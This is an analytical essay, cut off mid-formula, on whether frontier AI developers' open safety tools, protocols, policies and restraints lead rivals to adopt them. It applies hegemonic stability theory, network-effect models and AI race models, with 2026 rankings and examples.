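# Whether a dominant AI developer's open safety standards lead others to adopt them

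## What does it mean to release an AI safety standard openly, and what counts as adopting it?

An open safety standard is a safety tool, technical protocol, written policy or rule of conduct that its maker publishes for anyone to use. AI companies regularly publish such standards, such as software that tests a model for dangerous behaviour or a policy on which models the company will hold back. The most important companies here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They worry, among other things, about people using their models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about models escaping human control. A safeguard inside one company's model does little against these dangers if a rival offers an equally capable model without it, so much of a standard's value depends on how many other companies adopt it.

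Some leading developers believe that others will follow their example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built its strategy on this belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the idea a "Race to the Top" and holds that it works best for the company in the lead. Judging whether it works requires knowing exactly what a company shares when it publishes a standard and what another company must do to count as adopting that standard.

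### Public goods, and things that are nearly public goods

Economists usually call something a "public good" only if it is both non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can easily keep others from using it. National defence is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses a streetlight to illustrate non-excludability, because Bob, who pays for it, cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting.

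A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that nobody can be kept from using. Food has neither property, and some goods have only one. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives academic journals as an example of a "club good", which many people can use at once but a publisher can lock away. Its example of the reverse is ocean fish, which are open to all but run out. A safety filter that a company keeps for its own products is also a club good, because any number of companies could run it and only secrecy or a licence keeps them from doing so. Publication removes that barrier, and in this sense a developer can turn a safety measure into a public good by its own decision.

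The fit is imperfect, though. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety itself from the means of producing it. A lower risk of catastrophe protects everyone, including companies that did nothing to reduce it, which tempts companies to free-ride by leaving the work to others. Safety tools and procedures, however, need people to maintain them and specialists to apply them. Those specialists are scarce, and an engineer who spends a month installing safeguards at one company is unavailable to others during that time. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives governments, and presumably companies, a reason to keep them private.

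Publication may also help attackers study a filter in order to defeat it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness known as the Columbia Convening, responds to this concern with a parallel from computer security. In that field, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, most specialists think that open tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of the tools anyway. The parallel seems sound for software that tests models. It is weaker for a technique that also raises a model's capability, because the attacker then gains a way to improve a model as well as knowledge of the defence.

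### Four things a leader can open

The simplest thing to release openly is a tool, meaning code that tests a model or filters its inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard, first published in 2023, is a language model that labels requests and replies as safe or unsafe. A company that adopts it avoids doing the research itself, but has to pay for the computing power to run it and accept that it will wrongly block some harmless requests. The company also gains some independence. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* points out that developers who hold their own safety tools keep control of them when a supplier changes a model without warning.

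A technical protocol is an agreed format or procedure that lets different companies' systems work together. Content Credentials, for example, is an open format for attaching a signed record of origin to an image or video. The first image generator to use it gains little if no website reads the record. Each new user makes the format more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect.

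A written policy is open in a looser sense, since any company can read it and write its own version. The main example in AI is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023.

Finally, a leader can openly adopt a practice that reduces its speed or secrecy, such as pausing development or letting outsiders inspect it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Any rival could have done this earlier without Anthropic's help or permission. Anthropic added an example rather than a file to download, along with whatever it learns about running such a scheme. Amodei stresses the value of showing that a responsible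 practice is possible at all.

### The cost that openness leaves in place

Releasing a standard openly spares other developers the cost of inventing it, but not the cost of complying with it. Suppose a standard is worth *b* to a rival, working it out from scratch would cost *i*, and complying with it costs *c*. While the leader keeps the standard secret, the rival adopts it only if *b* is greater than *i* + *c*. Once the leader publishes it, the rival no longer has to spend *i*, and adopts the standard if *b* is greater than *c*. Publication therefore changes the decision only for companies whose *b* lies between *c* and *i* + *c*.

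If a filter costs 10 to develop and 2 to run, and is worth 5 to a rival, the rival would not build it but will use it once it is released for free. A pause in development might instead cost nothing to invent and 10 to carry out. If it is also worth 5 to the rival, publishing the idea will not lead the rival to pause, because pausing still costs more than it is worth.

By this reasoning, publication should encourage adoption most for tools, where invention is usually the larger part of the cost, and least for practices. For protocols, *b* grows as others join, so an early group of users can make adoption worthwhile for companies that would have refused at the start. Policies complicate the analysis because a company can copy the text at little cost and begins to incur the main expense only when it follows it.

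Blomquist and colleagues give a general reason to expect that compliance will often cost a company more than it brings in. The benefits of safety spread over everyone, so no company can capture them, while each company pays its own compliance costs. This may not hold in every case, because customers, staff or lawmakers can raise the value of adopting a standard. Rivals may also not know what compliance would cost them, and a leader that admits inspectors and stays in business gives them some evidence.

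### A ladder of adoption

A company can copy a standard's wording without accepting the burdens of following it, so it makes little sense to ask only whether the company has adopted the standard. Degrees of adoption can be ranked in five levels.

At the lowest level of adoption, a company endorses the standard. Sixteen companies did so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish frontier safety frameworks. Signing such a commitment requires almost no immediate action from a company.

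A company goes further than endorsing a standard when it publishes its own version, as OpenAI did in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to measured levels of danger. Outsiders can then hold the company to a text, but they still cannot tell whether anyone inside consults it. Endorsing and publishing both count as nominal adoption, which becomes substantive when a company changes its decisions because of the standard.

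The most important decision is usually whether, when and to whom to release a model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Both companies let a safety concern govern a release, as a developer adopting a standard at this level would, but neither case shows that another developer's standard was the reason. Z.ai, for example, may have acted on its own judgement or under pressure from elsewhere, and separate evidence would be needed to establish which.

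A still higher level of adoption is letting people the company does not employ check whether it follows its own rules. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are an example, and Amodei reported in November 2026 that the company had begun working with them. The public then no longer has to rely entirely on the developer's own account of its compliance.

On the top rung of adoption, a company keeps to the standard even when compliance delays a product, loses revenue or lets a rival pull ahead. Promises to pause development are the hardest test, and companies' record on them is poor. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on safety. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, as Axios reported in *AI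 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Amodei, however, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Both accounts may be right, since a company can accept a loss in a particular case and still delete its general promise to do so. But the promise probably matters more to a rival deciding whether to match the leader, because the rival can read it in advance.

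Companies do not always move through these levels of adoption in order. A company that uses a leader's open tool every day has adopted it in substance, even if it has signed nothing and never mentions the tool. Anyone can count signatures and published frameworks, but companies make most release decisions in private. Counting only what is public therefore tends to overstate how far policies have spread and to miss some of the spread of tools.

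### Who leads in December 2026

A dominant developer, or leader, is an AI company whose models, market share or reputation give it more influence over the field than any rival. Several companies can share the position, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do in December 2026. They make the most capable models, and their order has changed repeatedly within one autumn.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines many benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. In early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on the index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google ranked seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. By the end of the month, Google's new model had tied with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google took first place on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon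 is the new #1*, 2026), but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. Google released another model on 18 November, which came third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The same three companies have the best reputation for safety, at least as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers measure it. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. But none of the nine companies earned better than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

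Chinese developers follow some months behind, mostly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter them. Estimates of the gap vary:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.
- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July, against six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
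- Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that the gap could widen to nine months. It pointed to tighter US controls on advanced chips and to new defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

The nine-month figure is partly a forecast. In the standings Tom's Hardware cites, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which pushed Chinese models slightly further down. It is more certain that Chinese models are behind than how far behind they are. Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that general capability benchmarks have consistently placed China months behind, even while people in Washington say it is about to catch up.

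"Dominant" therefore describes a small group more often than one firm. Gemini 4 Carbon held first place for less than a month, which is hardly long enough for that lead to make rivals copy a policy. If other companies do follow a leader, they are more likely responding to something that lasts longer, such as its reputation or market share, or to the three leaders acting alike. Even if all three applied the same safeguard to models above a certain level of capability, the estimates above suggest it would cover the whole field for only four to nine months, until a developer outside the group published the weights of an equally capable model.

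## Why would a dominant firm pay for a standard that its rivals can use free?

A company that develops and publishes a safety standard pays the whole cost of development, while its rivals can use it for free. International relations scholars have long studied the same problem among countries. Open trade and stable currencies benefit every trading country, including those that do nothing to maintain them, and no world government exists to collect contributions. The best-known answer is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that common goods appear when one actor, called a hegemon, is dominant enough to gain by paying for them or to make others pay.

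### One stabiliser

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started the theory with *The World in Depression* (1973), a book about the slump of the 1930s. According to the summary in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025), he blamed the slump on a lack of leadership. No country kept its market open to others' goods, lent more abroad when times were bad, or supplied emergency credit. Each protected its own interests, which made the system they all depended on unstable. He concluded that the world economy needs exactly one stabiliser.

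*The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gives a reason a hegemon would take on this job. In a large group, people who share an interest often do not act on it, because one member's contribution makes little difference and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. The exception is a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a common good to supply it alone. A world economy with a hegemon is a group of this kind.

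The condition for lone supply is simple. If a common good costs *C* and is worth *B* to the whole group, a member that receives a share *s* of the benefit will pay for it alone when

*s* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose a safety standard costs 100 to develop and is worth 400 to the AI industry. A company that receives 40% of the benefit gains 160, so it comes out 60 ahead even if no rival contributes. A company that receives 20% gains only 80, so it would lose 20 by developing the standard alone. The industry would be 300 better off in either case, but it gets the standard only if one company's share is above the break-even point of 25%.

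The company that pays need not be generous, and it need not mind that its rivals collect the other 240 without paying. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) points out that Olson and Richard Zeckhauser expected this lopsided result in military alliances, where the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

However, a leader that pays alone will probably supply less than the industry would want. Suppose adding tests for cyberattack skills to the standard would cost another 30 and be worth another 60 to the industry. The company with a 40% share would gain only 24, so it would leave them out.

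### Making others pay

The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed a version of the theory that accepted the argument about common goods but gave more weight to state power, according to *Hegemonic Stability Theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989). In their version, a hegemon supports open trade because openness makes it richer and more powerful, and it has ways to get reluctant countries to take part.

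Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) describes how a hegemon can influence other countries' economic policies. It can set an example, which other countries may copy even when its policies suit them badly. It can use force against much weaker countries, though Krasner considers force an inefficient way to change economic policy. Most importantly, it can offer access to its large home market, or withhold aid and compete ruinously against a weaker country's exports in other markets.

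Britain did all of this in the nineteenth century. Its free-trade thinkers had followers across Europe, it forced India into the international economy, and by abolishing its grain tariffs it gave farmers on the Continent a reason to want open trade. After 1945 the United States used its economic leverage to make Britain give up trade preferences within its empire. It also protected its allies militarily, which Krasner calls an overwhelming incentive for them to accept an open system.

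*The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), by the political scientist Duncan Snidal, separates benevolent from coercive leadership, a distinction that *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* takes up. Under benevolent leadership, the dominant country pays and others benefit. Under coercive leadership, a country that would rather keep its tariffs may lower them anyway because refusing would leave it worse off.

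### Small groups and lasting institutions

Snidal's main argument was that the theory does not need a single hegemon. In the example above, a company with 20% of the benefit would not pay 100 for a standard worth 80 to it. But if two such companies split the cost, each pays 50 for a benefit of 80. Snidal concluded that a small group can replace a hegemon, and that a hegemon's decline may even improve cooperation, because countries that relied on it then have to work together.

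This result fits AI, where several companies share the lead, but they still have to agree on who pays. With only two companies, each does better by paying, because the standard will fail if either refuses. If a third company also has a 20% share, any two of the three can afford the standard. Splitting the cost three ways would leave each company about 47 ahead, but a company that let the other two pay would be 80 ahead, so all three might wait for the others to pay.

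The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says that a subgroup able to supply a good faces its own collective action problem. Hausken and Plümper reach a similar result in a formal model of several leading countries, where more than one combination of contributors can be stable and the countries disagree about which to settle on. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, which deals with how great powers manage economic crises, adds that a group needs power, global interests and an institution that shapes its members' behaviour to act as a hegemon.

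Robert Keohane, another political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that such institutions can outlast the power that built them. They let countries monitor and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation worthwhile without an enforcer. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create. His evidence was that the main trade and monetary arrangements survived the relative decline of the United States in the 1970s.

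Carvalho and colleagues reach a more qualified conclusion with a model in which the leading country chooses whether trade is governed by rules or by power. Establishing rules is expensive, and only a hegemon will pay for it. A country with a smaller lead would gain in the short run by abandoning the rules and exploiting its size. It may still keep rules that it inherits, because it expects to lose the lead one day and would then want their protection. This requires that the lead change hands often enough, that countries care enough about the future, and that the cost of re-establishing the rules be moderate. If that cost is too high, nobody pays it, and if it is very low, leaders drop the rules whenever they are inconvenient, since a later hegemon can easily restore them.

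AI companies meet the first condition, since the lead changed hands several times in autumn 2026. A company that expects to be in second place by spring has some reason to keep rules that would restrain the leader. Written policies seem less likely to meet the cost condition, because a company can delete a promise and restore it later at little expense, apart from the damage to its credibility. In the model, rules that cost little to restore come and go.

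### How well the theory fits the history of trade

Krasner tested the theory on trade since 1820. He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how concentrated trade was within regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading countries' income per person, total size, and shares of world trade and investment. He then divided the record into six periods.

| Period | Position of the leading economy | Openness of trade | Does the theory explain it? |
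|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Rose | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain in relative decline | Fell modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain declining further | Rose | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States strongest | Fell sharply | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States dominant | Rose | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States in relative decline | No clear turn towards closure | Not fully |

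Three successes out of six is a weak result for a theory built largely with these periods in mind. Keohane (1997), in *Problematic Lucidity*, wrote that Krasner had plainly failed to answer his own questions, although his article had set the agenda for years of useful research. One of the three successes may also be weaker than it looks, since Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, noted that other researchers were beginning to question whether nineteenth-century Britain was a hegemon in any meaningful sense.

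The period between the wars fits the theory least well. The United States had become the strongest economy in the world, yet it raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, and the second increase set off a wave of protection elsewhere. Krasner notes that its lead was smaller than Britain's had been. The American share of world trade was only 26% larger than the next country's, while Britain's in the late nineteenth century had been about twice any other country's. But American leaders hardly tried to open trade. Krasner's explanation is that earlier policies had strengthened domestic groups that then blocked a change of course. A country or company can therefore be large enough to gain from supplying a common good and still not supply it, if the people who decide have other interests.

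Critics have also questioned whether trade was a fair test. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists three disputed assumptions: that a hegemon prefers free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that only a privileged group can supply it. The political scientist John Conybeare pointed out that a country can shut out a particular partner with tariffs or quotas. Hausken and Plümper reply that such exclusion is possible but costly, so open trade still comes close to being a public good. Conybeare's objection has less force against a published safety tool, because its maker can hardly take public code back from one rival.

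More recent evidence supports the theory somewhat better. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, collected 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. They found that hegemons are disproportionately likely to sign treaties and that other countries turn towards rising powers, as South America turned from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century. Countries that sign more treaties with each other also trade more, even after the researchers account for tariffs and trade agreements, which suggests that the treaties matter in practice. But a powerful country has more business to settle with others, so its many treaties do not prove that its power made others agree.

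### From countries to companies

Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea of a privileged group to AI, but they focus on states. They suggest that a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own benefit and so help everyone, although powers acting separately could also speed up an AI race. Companies differ from states in what they gain from supplying a standard and in how they can spread it.

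Britain was the world's most important trading country for about a century, but an AI company may lose first place within weeks. Suppose the standard in the example is useful for five years and yields the industry 80 a year. A company that expects to receive 40% of the benefit in the first year and 20% in each of the next four would expect to gain 32 plus four times 16, or 96. That is less than the standard's cost of 100, so the company would not pay for it. This may overstate the problem, because a company that loses first place in a capability ranking may keep much of its share of the benefit. That share depends on its revenue and on how much it would lose if an accident anywhere in the industry scared off customers or led to harsh laws, and these probably change more slowly than benchmark scores.

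Even a company that dominates its industry may receive only a small share of a safety standard's benefit, because much of the benefit can go to the public. For example, the public receives most of the benefit when nobody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. Suppose a standard costs 100 and is worth 4,000 to the public and 200 to the industry. A company that receives 40% of the industry's benefit would gain only 80, so it would not pay 100 for the standard, even though the total benefit is 42 times the cost.

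However, publishing a standard can also bring a company private rewards that the basic condition leaves out. Olson recognized that someone may supply a common good as a by-product when a private benefit is attached to it. A safety standard might bring its author customers, recruits or a hearing with lawmakers. If these rewards are worth 30 to the company with a 20% share, its total gain rises from 80 to 110 and it will pay for the standard alone. Smaller companies may therefore supply standards too, so publishing one does not in itself show that a company is dominant.

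But a reputation for safety is worth most when rivals do not have one. If the reward of 30 falls to 5 once everyone has adopted the standard, the company gains only 85 in total and would have been better off not paying. A leader that publishes for its reputation may want praise more than it wants rivals to adopt the standard, which conflicts with the hope that its example will lead them to improve their safety.

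Writing the rules brings another kind of benefit, which grows as others adopt them. A company that bases a standard on its own methods avoids the cost of converting to someone else's. In the model that Broner and colleagues built to explain their treaty data, countries that align with a hegemon move towards the policies it prefers, and those whose own preferences differ most stand to lose most. A leading AI company can benefit from writing the rules without intending to shut rivals out, though some critics accuse such companies of using standards for that purpose.

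Companies differ most from hegemons in their power over others. An AI developer cannot impose a tariff on a rival, offer it military protection, or control its access to a large home market. It can put conditions on its own customers, such as requiring businesses that use its model to run a particular filter, but these do not bind a rival serving other customers. Setting an example is the main method on Krasner's list that a developer can still use.

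### Paying for a standard does not make others use it

The condition for lone supply takes adoption for granted. In the example, the standard is worth 400 to the industry, but a safety standard that sits unused on a website is worth very little. If *a* is the fraction of the benefit that materialises, given how many companies adopt the standard, the leader should pay only when

*s* × *a* × *B* > *C*.

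For the company with a 40% share, *a* must be greater than 62.5%. The leader therefore needs to predict what its rivals will do before it can decide whether to pay, and the benevolent version of the theory provides no way to do so. The coercive version does, because the leader can punish rivals that refuse, but AI companies mostly cannot do this.

How much this matters depends on the kind of good. AI Impacts (2016), a project that researches the future of AI, describes economist Scott Barrett's classification of common goods. Some need only a "single best effort", as when one capable country deflects an asteroid and protects everyone. Others depend on the weakest effort, as when a disease survives in the one country that fails to eradicate it. Some require mutual restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons, and others need only coordination on a common choice, such as a standard for measuring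 time.

AI Impacts applies this scheme to governments developing superintelligent AI. It treats the technical problem of making such a system safe as one of single best effort, and the temptation to seize the benefits for one country as one of mutual restraint. The same division works for open standards. Hegemonic stability theory is best at explaining why a leader would discover a safety technique or write a testing tool, since one company can do that for everyone. It explains much less about a pause in development or a rule against releasing dangerous models, because a single capable company that ignores the rule can undo most of the benefit.

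Broner and colleagues offer one way for a hegemon to win adoption without coercion. In their model, two countries trade more profitably when their policies are similar. If the hegemon is large enough, other countries benefit from copying its policies, and each one that does gives the rest another reason to follow, until even a country that dislikes the policies prefers to adopt them. Some AI standards may spread this way, especially technical protocols, where compatibility with a large company is valuable. But the model relies on gains from trade between the parties. Two AI developers competing for the same customers gain little from having similar limits on dangerous models, and one may gain more by not having them.

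In Krasner's account, Britain supplied free trade but the United States did not adopt it, even in the period that fits the theory best. Britain opened its own market and helped spread free trade through much of Europe, but it had too little power to entice or compel the United States, whose economy was larger than Britain's by 1860. The United States remained protectionist for the rest of the century, while cheap grain from the Midwest poured into Europe and Britain let its own farming decline.

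## When do rivals free-ride, and when does adopting pay for itself?

Even when a safety standard is free to use, a rival has to decide whether following it is worthwhile, which often depends on what other companies have done. Some standards become more useful as more companies adopt them, while others put the companies that follow them at a disadvantage to those that don't, and a single formula covers both cases.

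### The gain from adopting a standard

Take an industry of *N* companies, in which *k* of a company's rivals have already adopted a standard. The company's gain from joining them is

*b* + *nk* − *c* − *d*(*N* − 1 − *k*).

As before, *c* is the cost of compliance, but the private benefit *b* is now the standard's value to the company if nobody else uses it. Each rival that has adopted the standard adds a network benefit *n*, and each rival that has not adds a competitive loss *d*. For example, a company that spends two months testing a model may lose customers to each rival that skips the tests. The company adopts the standard if *b* plus the network benefits is greater than *c* plus the competitive losses.

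The formula leaves out the safety that other companies' adoption brings, because a free-rider enjoys it too.

The table applies the formula to three invented standards in an industry of five companies.

| Rivals that have already adopted (*k*) | Tool (*b*=3, *n*=1, *c*=2, *d*=0) | Protocol (*b*=1, *n*=2, *c*=4, *d*=0) | Costly restraint (*b*=1, *n*=0, *c*=2, *d*=2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −9 |
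| 1 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

A company gains 1 by using the tool alone and more as others join, perhaps because more users find more of its faults. The leader therefore only has to publish the tool for it to spread. Rivals may still leave the leader to maintain the tool, even though they use it.

### Protocols need an ally

The first company to adopt the protocol loses 3 and the second loses 1, so a company that looks only at its immediate gain will wait until two others have adopted. The leader therefore needs one ally, after which a third company gains 1 by joining. When all five companies use the protocol, each gains 5. The ally's early loss is small enough that the leader could offset it, for example by doing some of the ally's engineering work.

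Katz and Shapiro (1985) modelled markets with network effects of this kind in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. Buyers in their model have to guess how large each network will become, so the same costs and tastes can lead to several stable outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that seller does dominate. Similarly, a protocol with a famous sponsor may spread because companies expect it to.

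However, Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. In their model, when all products are compatible, all firms always sell the same amount, so a firm that buyers favoured loses its advantage. Small firms and those with weak reputations tend to want compatibility. A dominant AI developer may therefore have the best chance of spreading a protocol but the least reason to open it. This is probably less of a problem for safety protocols, since few customers choose an image generator for how it records an image's origin.

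Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one if firms have incomplete information. They call this "excess inertia" and found that it cannot happen if firms have identical preferences and complete information.

With complete information, the leader in the example could adopt the protocol without recruiting an ally, because the second company would foresee that a third would follow, then a fourth and a fifth. This reasoning fails when companies are unsure what the others will do. If the second company joins, it gains 5 if the other three follow and loses 1 if none does, so it should join if it thinks they have more than a one in six chance of following. The leader risks losing 3, so it needs the chance that everyone will follow to be above three in eight. Companies can reduce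 such doubts by telling one another their plans, and Farrell and Saloner also examine how far communication solves the problem.

### Restraint as a prisoner's dilemma

The third standard, a costly restraint such as a promise to hold back dangerous models, fails in every row of the table. A leader that restrains itself alone loses 9, because four rivals gain on it at once. Even if all four rivals comply, the fifth company ends up 1 worse off by joining them, since it loses 2 by complying and gets a private benefit of only 1.

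The companies may all lose out as a result. Suppose each company that adopts the restraint brings a benefit of 1 to every other company, by reducing the chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. Each company's total payoff is then as follows.

| Rivals that comply | Payoff from complying | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
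| 4 | 3 | 4 |

A company does better by refusing in every row, so all five refuse and get 0. If all five complied, each would get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

If even one of the five companies stays out of the agreement, the four that restrain themselves only break even, while the fifth gets 4. All five would benefit from a contract that bound everyone, but a leader cannot create one by publishing a policy. The example may understate the difficulty, because it counts what cautious companies lose to their rivals but not what those rivals gain. If the fifth company also won 2 from each of the four that complied, it would get 12 by refusing instead of 4.

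Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a similar problem in safety research. If only one lab lets outsiders try to refute its safety claims, it pays for the extra work and may fall behind the others. Navaie suggests that journals and conferences could require such checks before publication, funders could pay for them, and regulators could write them into their rules. In the formula, a journal's requirement raises *b*, a grant lowers *c*, and a regulation that binds every company removes *d*. Navaie does not expect any of these to eliminate the disadvantage for a lab that competes purely on capability.

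A larger private benefit can also change the kind of problem the companies face. If *b* were 3 instead of 1, a company would still lose by restraining itself if any rival refused, but it would gain 1 if all four complied. Nobody would then want to break an agreement that everyone else was keeping, and the main obstacle would be a lack of trust. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It suits a conditional commitment, a promise that holds only while rivals keep similar standards. A company might value restraint this highly if it feared its own model could cause a disaster that would ruin the company.

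### When safety depends on the least careful company

The prisoner's dilemma above assumes that each company's restraint adds the same amount of safety, but how well a rule against dangerous releases works depends mostly on the least careful company. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished such "weakest-link" goods from "best-shot" goods, such as a testing tool, which need only a single best effort.

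In theory, people should free-ride most on best-shot goods, where one person's effort makes everyone else's unnecessary, and least on weakest-link goods, where nobody can make up for a person who shirks. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which players contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed both predictions.

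If the benefit of 4 in the example arrived only when all five companies complied, the fifth company would get 3 by complying and 0 by refusing. Universal restraint would then be stable once reached, although no company would want to go first.

But this holds only if the weakest link gains nothing by refusing. If the fifth company wins 2 from each of its four cautious rivals, it gets 8 by refusing, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers could well be in this position, because they compete for the same customers.

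### Races

Economists and AI researchers have studied this temptation with models of a race to build powerful AI. These models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In that paper's model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

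The danger depends on three numbers:

- *N*, the number of teams.
- *e*, the "enmity" between them, which is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- *μ*, the top of the range from which each team's capability comes. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

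1 − *μ*/(*eN*),

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *eN*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Information mostly makes matters worse. If two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks.

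That result is a problem for open safety standards, since many require companies to publish what their models can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

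The two models disagree mainly because of timing. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model can respond to what they see, and the threat that a rival will resume racing gives each a reason to hold back. That seems closer to the situation of frontier AI developers, who release several models a year and can revise their plans between releases.

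Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms sometimes restrain themselves without government enforcement. Firms race when the risk of disaster is low and slow down out of self-interest alone when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be stable. This middle range resembles the assurance game, in which a company restrains itself if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

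The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

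### How much one lab's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

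When the three labs race, they put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for them together cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, close to a complete halt. This extends the time to finish to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the probability would fall only to 47%.

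Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, the reduction has to be at least 0.25% a month, which is the rate *r* at which the labs discount future profits. A racing lab demands

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

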